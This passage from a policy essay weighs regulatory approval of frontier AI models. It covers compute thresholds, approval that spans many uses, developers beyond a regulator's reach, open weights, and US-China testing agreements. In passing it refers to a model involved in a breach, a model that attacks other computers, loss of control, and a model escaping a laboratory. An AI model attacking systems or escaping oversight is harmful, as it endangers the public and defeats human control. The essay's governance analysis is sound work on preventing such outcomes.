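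The exemptions also leave out dangerous models. LawAI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If it used fewer, it was not a "frontier model" under California's law. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models will fall below any fixed compute threshold. LawAI therefore proposes applying the reporting duty to every general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds. This would close part of the gap without burdening small companies, but it would miss a dangerous model that a small company built cheaply.

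### One approval for many uses

Regulators approve a medicine for particular diseases, but customers use a single AI model to write software, advise patients and manage money. No regulator could check every use in advance, and an agency that tried would probably delay many harmless uses.

The usual reply is to limit what the regulator looks for. California's recommendations cover only catastrophic risk and leave discrimination, job losses and harm to children to other laws. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, the regulator does not need a full list of its uses, but she would still have to consider what access customers were likely to give it. Approving a model that has permission to run a company's computers requires stronger evidence than approving one that only answers questions.

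Hadfield and Clark reply that governments should set goals and leave the methods to others, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The EU's experience supports this. Officials had to stretch its definition of an incident, which was written for products such as medical software, to cover a model that attacks other computers, and a court might not accept their interpretation.

### Developers outside the regulator's reach

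A national regulator can keep a foreign model out of its market. The EU's duties already apply to any model on the European market, wherever its developer is based, and Hassabis would apply the American tests to every frontier model regardless of origin. But keeping a model out of a market does not stop a foreign developer from training it or using it in its own country, and a model that escaped from a laboratory abroad could do damage anywhere.

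Models with published weights are even harder to regulate, since no authority can recall them. A regulator outside China can require developers under her authority to get approval before publishing weights, and she has good reason to demand more evidence at that point because publication is irreversible. She cannot require this of developers in China, such as Zhipu AI, which publishes its models' weights. TechCentral reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, believes broad access makes AI more secure.

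Opponents conclude that approval would slow only the most careful developers. Whether they are right depends on how foreign developers respond. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 1%, with 0.8 percentage points from developers the regulator can reach and 0.2 from foreign developers it cannot. If approval halves the first part and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.6%. The foreign risk would have to triple, to 0.6 points, to cancel this reduction. That could happen if foreign developers took the lead and were much less careful, but approval can still reduce the total risk when some developers are outside the regulator's reach.

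An international agreement would address the problem more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that the United States and China agree to test models before release, including for alignment, and to limit how fast AI improves itself. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. An article on LawAI's site argues that these aims conflict, because a country that expects to stay behind permanently has little reason to give up its best chance of catching up. It suggests that the United States offer equal access to chips in return for a mutual slowdown, much as Soviet and American negotiators accepted rough parity in nuclear weapons.

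The argument about incentives is persuasive, but equal access to chips would leave the United States with little protection if China broke the agreement. Each government would therefore need to check what the other's developers were doing before they released a model, inside data centres that both governments regard as strategically important. Neither the EU nor any American state yet has the right to station inspectors permanently at its own developers.
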